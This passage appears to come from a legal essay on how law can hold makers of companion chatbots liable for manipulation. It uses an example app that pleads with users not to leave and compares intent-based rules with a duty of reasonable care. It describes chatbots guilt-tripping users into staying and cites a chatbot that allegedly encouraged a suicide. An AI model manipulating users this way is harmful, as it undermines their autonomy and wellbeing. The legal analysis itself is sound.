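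The app could have said "sleep well", so it had an alternative. It can observe whether the user writes back, but nobody can yet tell whether it foresees that pleading will work. Whether the system benefited in the relevant sense depends on how the pleading arose. It did if training rewarded pleading, but if pleading spread only because managers kept releasing the version with the higher return, the benefit went to the company.

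This raises the problem of what counts as the system. A finished model might keep pleading with users to stay even if the pleas began to drive them away. The company's cycle of training, testing and release would soon remove the pleas, because fewer users would return. People at the company run that cycle, and it is organised to keep users even if the chatbot is not. An investigator who looks only at the chatbot could therefore find no intent, even though the process that produced it reliably selects for pleading.

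Ashton's best argument is that algorithms can be inspected in ways that people cannot. He quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head to see what he had intended. An expert can at least rerun a chatbot thousands of times with one thing changed. Such evidence would also be relevant to judging the company that owns the chatbot. Ashton does not equate an algorithm's intent with its owner's, but he points out that an owner would find it harder to deny knowing what the algorithm was going to do.

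He also considers side effects, which he thinks are the more likely way for an algorithm to do harm. In English law, a person has oblique intent when they do not want a result but know it is virtually certain. Somebody who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) warns that a narrow definition of intent lets unacceptable outcomes pass as unintended side effects. The definitions it offers do not require knowing what the system was trying to maximise, so they would suit a regulator who cannot see the system's reward.

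Lost sleep would be a side effect of the plea, but it fits the definition badly because no particular user is virtually certain to lose sleep, even though some users in a million almost certainly will. This leaves open whether near certainty about a crowd should count as certainty about a person, a question that does not arise in the example of the bomb on the aircraft.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, tried to turn this approach into law while the Act was still a draft. They proposed to identify "purposefully manipulative" techniques by incentive, intent and covertness, and to leave harm to a separate requirement in the Act. They concede that guilt trips can manipulate people who know it is happening, yet they require the action to be highly covert. The plea is close to an open guilt trip, so it could escape their definition. The European Commission avoided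 this gap in its later guidelines by basing the test on what a technique objectively aims to do.

Another difficulty is that their definition of an informed decision requires, among other things, that the decision be free of manipulation. But the Act prohibits a technique only if it impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision. An authority that used this definition to apply the Act would have to find manipulation before it could find the impairment that helps to establish manipulation.

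Gervais and Nay (2026) make the most recent proposal of this kind in *The Phantom Agent*. They draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and formed their own strategies, and propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. Whether conduct counts as intentional can vary with the legal purpose. They apply the approach to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider, and argue that courts can use it without making AI systems legal persons. This matters because courts have been reluctant to take that further step. Krook notes that patent authorities and courts in Europe and the United States have refused to recognise an AI system as an inventor.

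The main objection to this approach is that the law may not need to establish a system's goal. Even if an expert proves that the chatbot pleads in order to keep users, someone still has to decide whether its maker is responsible. Ashton shows that criminal law cannot treat the maker as an accessory, the usual route, because an accessory must assist a crime and an algorithm cannot commit one. And if the expert finds no such goal, the user has still received the same plea.

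### Attributing an intention to the maker

Krook describes four sources from which a court could take the missing intention: the designers, the purpose of the product, the user, or the foreseeable effects. These sources give different answers for the plea.

The example app's designers wanted warmth and high return, and at stage one none of them wanted pleading. The product's purpose is a more promising source of intent. Krook quotes Replika's description in an app store, which promised "an actual emotional connection", and infers that friendship with users was a directly intended result. By the same reasoning, a company that sells an AI partner should expect the partner to say it will miss someone. But this reasoning covers every affectionate remark, so it doesn't distinguish a fond goodnight from an attempt to keep the user from leaving. The user's intention conflicts with the pleading,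 because this user wants to sleep.

The remaining proposal is to judge the system by its foreseeable effects. Krook uses Jeremy Bentham's example of a hunter who shoots at a deer knowing that he is also likely to hit King William II. The hunter indirectly intends the king's death. On this view, a company that rewards a system when users return may indirectly intend whatever it knows is likely to follow. This goes further than the English rule Ashton describes, which requires virtual certainty. Krook treats even reasonably foreseeable results as intended for the purposes of the AI Act, and admits that the argument is circular: the developer intended the outcome because the outcome was foreseeable.

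A company's purpose can also fail to explain the worst outcomes. In 2023 a Belgian man killed himself after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which had allegedly encouraged him. Krook observes that a company that wants a user's attention gains nothing from the user's death. A standard based on purpose would therefore link the company more easily to a few extra minutes of chat than to a suicide, which is far more serious. A standard based on foreseeable harm avoids this problem.

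### Reasonable care in place of intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, and that rules requiring intent might therefore let their makers escape liability. They propose that, where a rule needs an intention, the law should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. For rules that would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they argue that liability should instead depend on whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

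In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats understood that he was frightening others, because people might otherwise censor themselves for fear of making a mistake. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no freedom to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. They add that nobody should be able to reduce their legal duties by replacing a human agent with a program. If the staff of a telephone service for lonely people begged callers not to hang up, its managers would be expected to find out and deal with it, and they should have the same duty if the service used software instead of staff.

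Their main examples are defamation and copyright, but the duties they list for defamation transfer easily to manipulation. A company should choose its training material with care, test thoroughly, filter harmful output and update the system as problems appear. It should also warn users, though a warning does not excuse a careless design. For the plea, this means reading a sample of goodbyes before each release and comparing versions by how much they pressure users as well as by whether users return. The plea itself is then mainly evidence of how the company worked. Even at stage one, the company is at fault if a careful company would have checked the goodbyes.

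*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that developers should not escape liability just because the exact path to a harm was novel, complex or obscure. This is the defence they are most likely to raise. The example app's maker may not have foreseen that its release test would lead to more pleas, but it could have foreseen that choosing versions by how many users returned might favour some form of pressure.

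Of Ayres and Balkin's two remedies, the duty of care is the better one. The other, a presumption that a program intends whatever is foreseeable, goes beyond the tort rule they cite, which requires substantial certainty. Ashton recounts that English criminal law tried a similar rule in *DPP v Smith* (1961), which held that people intended the natural consequences of their acts. The law soon changed because the rule blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Ayres and Balkin could answer that programs do not go to prison, but a finding that a chatbot "intended" to manipulate people would still damage its maker's reputation, and might lead a court to treat carelessness as something worse. The duty of care avoids these problems because it describes the fault accurately.

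A duty to take reasonable care against manipulation replaces the search for intent, but it gives companies little guidance until somebody defines manipulation. Defamation and copyright infringement already have legal definitions, so a company knows what its precautions must prevent. For the plea, the definition could come from a list like Washington's or from Klenk's test of reasons.

### Condemning charm or rewarding ignorance

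The usual objection to rules based on effects is that they would treat charm and good products as manipulation. People also return to an app because it is funny, and viewers start another episode because the last one ended on a cliffhanger. Comparing versions of an app does not separate these effects from manipulation, since the example app loses two returning users in 100 without its pleas but might lose five without its jokes.

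An effect on behaviour is not enough to justify a ban, and neither is an intent to influence behaviour. The writer of a cliffhanger intends to keep the audience, and a candidate who wears a suit intends to impress. A rule based on intent would cover both unless it also specified which intended influences are wrong. Whether a rule is based on effect or intent, it needs a further condition, such as serious harm, deception or the use of a listed technique.

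Evidence about why people stay in a conversation can help a regulator judge whether a system is manipulative. In the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, enjoyment did not explain why people stayed after a manipulative reply. It should explain why they stay for jokes they enjoy. This evidence would not settle every case, since curiosity can keep people talking after a manipulative reply and also keep them watching a good series, but it is more useful to a regulator than the length of the conversation.

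The complaint about rules based on intent is that they discourage companies from checking for manipulation. Suppose, with invented figures, that checking for pleas costs a company $20,000 and removing them costs $200,000 in lost subscriptions. If the law punishes only intended manipulation, a company that never checks pays nothing and risks no penalty. A company that checks and finds pleas must either give up the $200,000 or knowingly keep them and risk a penalty. Under a duty of care, a company that doesn't check might face a 10 percent chance of a $5 million judgment. That is an expected cost of $500,000, compared with $220,000 for checking and removing the pleas.

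The figures also show how much depends on enforcement. If the chance of a judgment fell below 4.4 percent, ignorance would be cheaper again.

Defenders of an intent requirement can point out that courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as knowledge, a doctrine Ashton also mentions. It covers managers who suspect that their app pleads with users and tell staff not to investigate, but not managers who never wondered. Texas's testing defence gives them a reason to check, but perhaps not to fix what they find.

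For trained systems, ignorance is the more serious of the two problems. A legislature can narrow an overbroad rule by adding a harm threshold or exempting fiction that the user has asked for. But it can make a rule based on intent cover behaviour that nobody looked for only by asking whether somebody should have looked, which is a question about care. Intent can still decide how severely to punish, because a maker that measured the pleas and kept them chose to continue exposing users to them, while a maker that missed them exposed users to the same pleas without making that choice.
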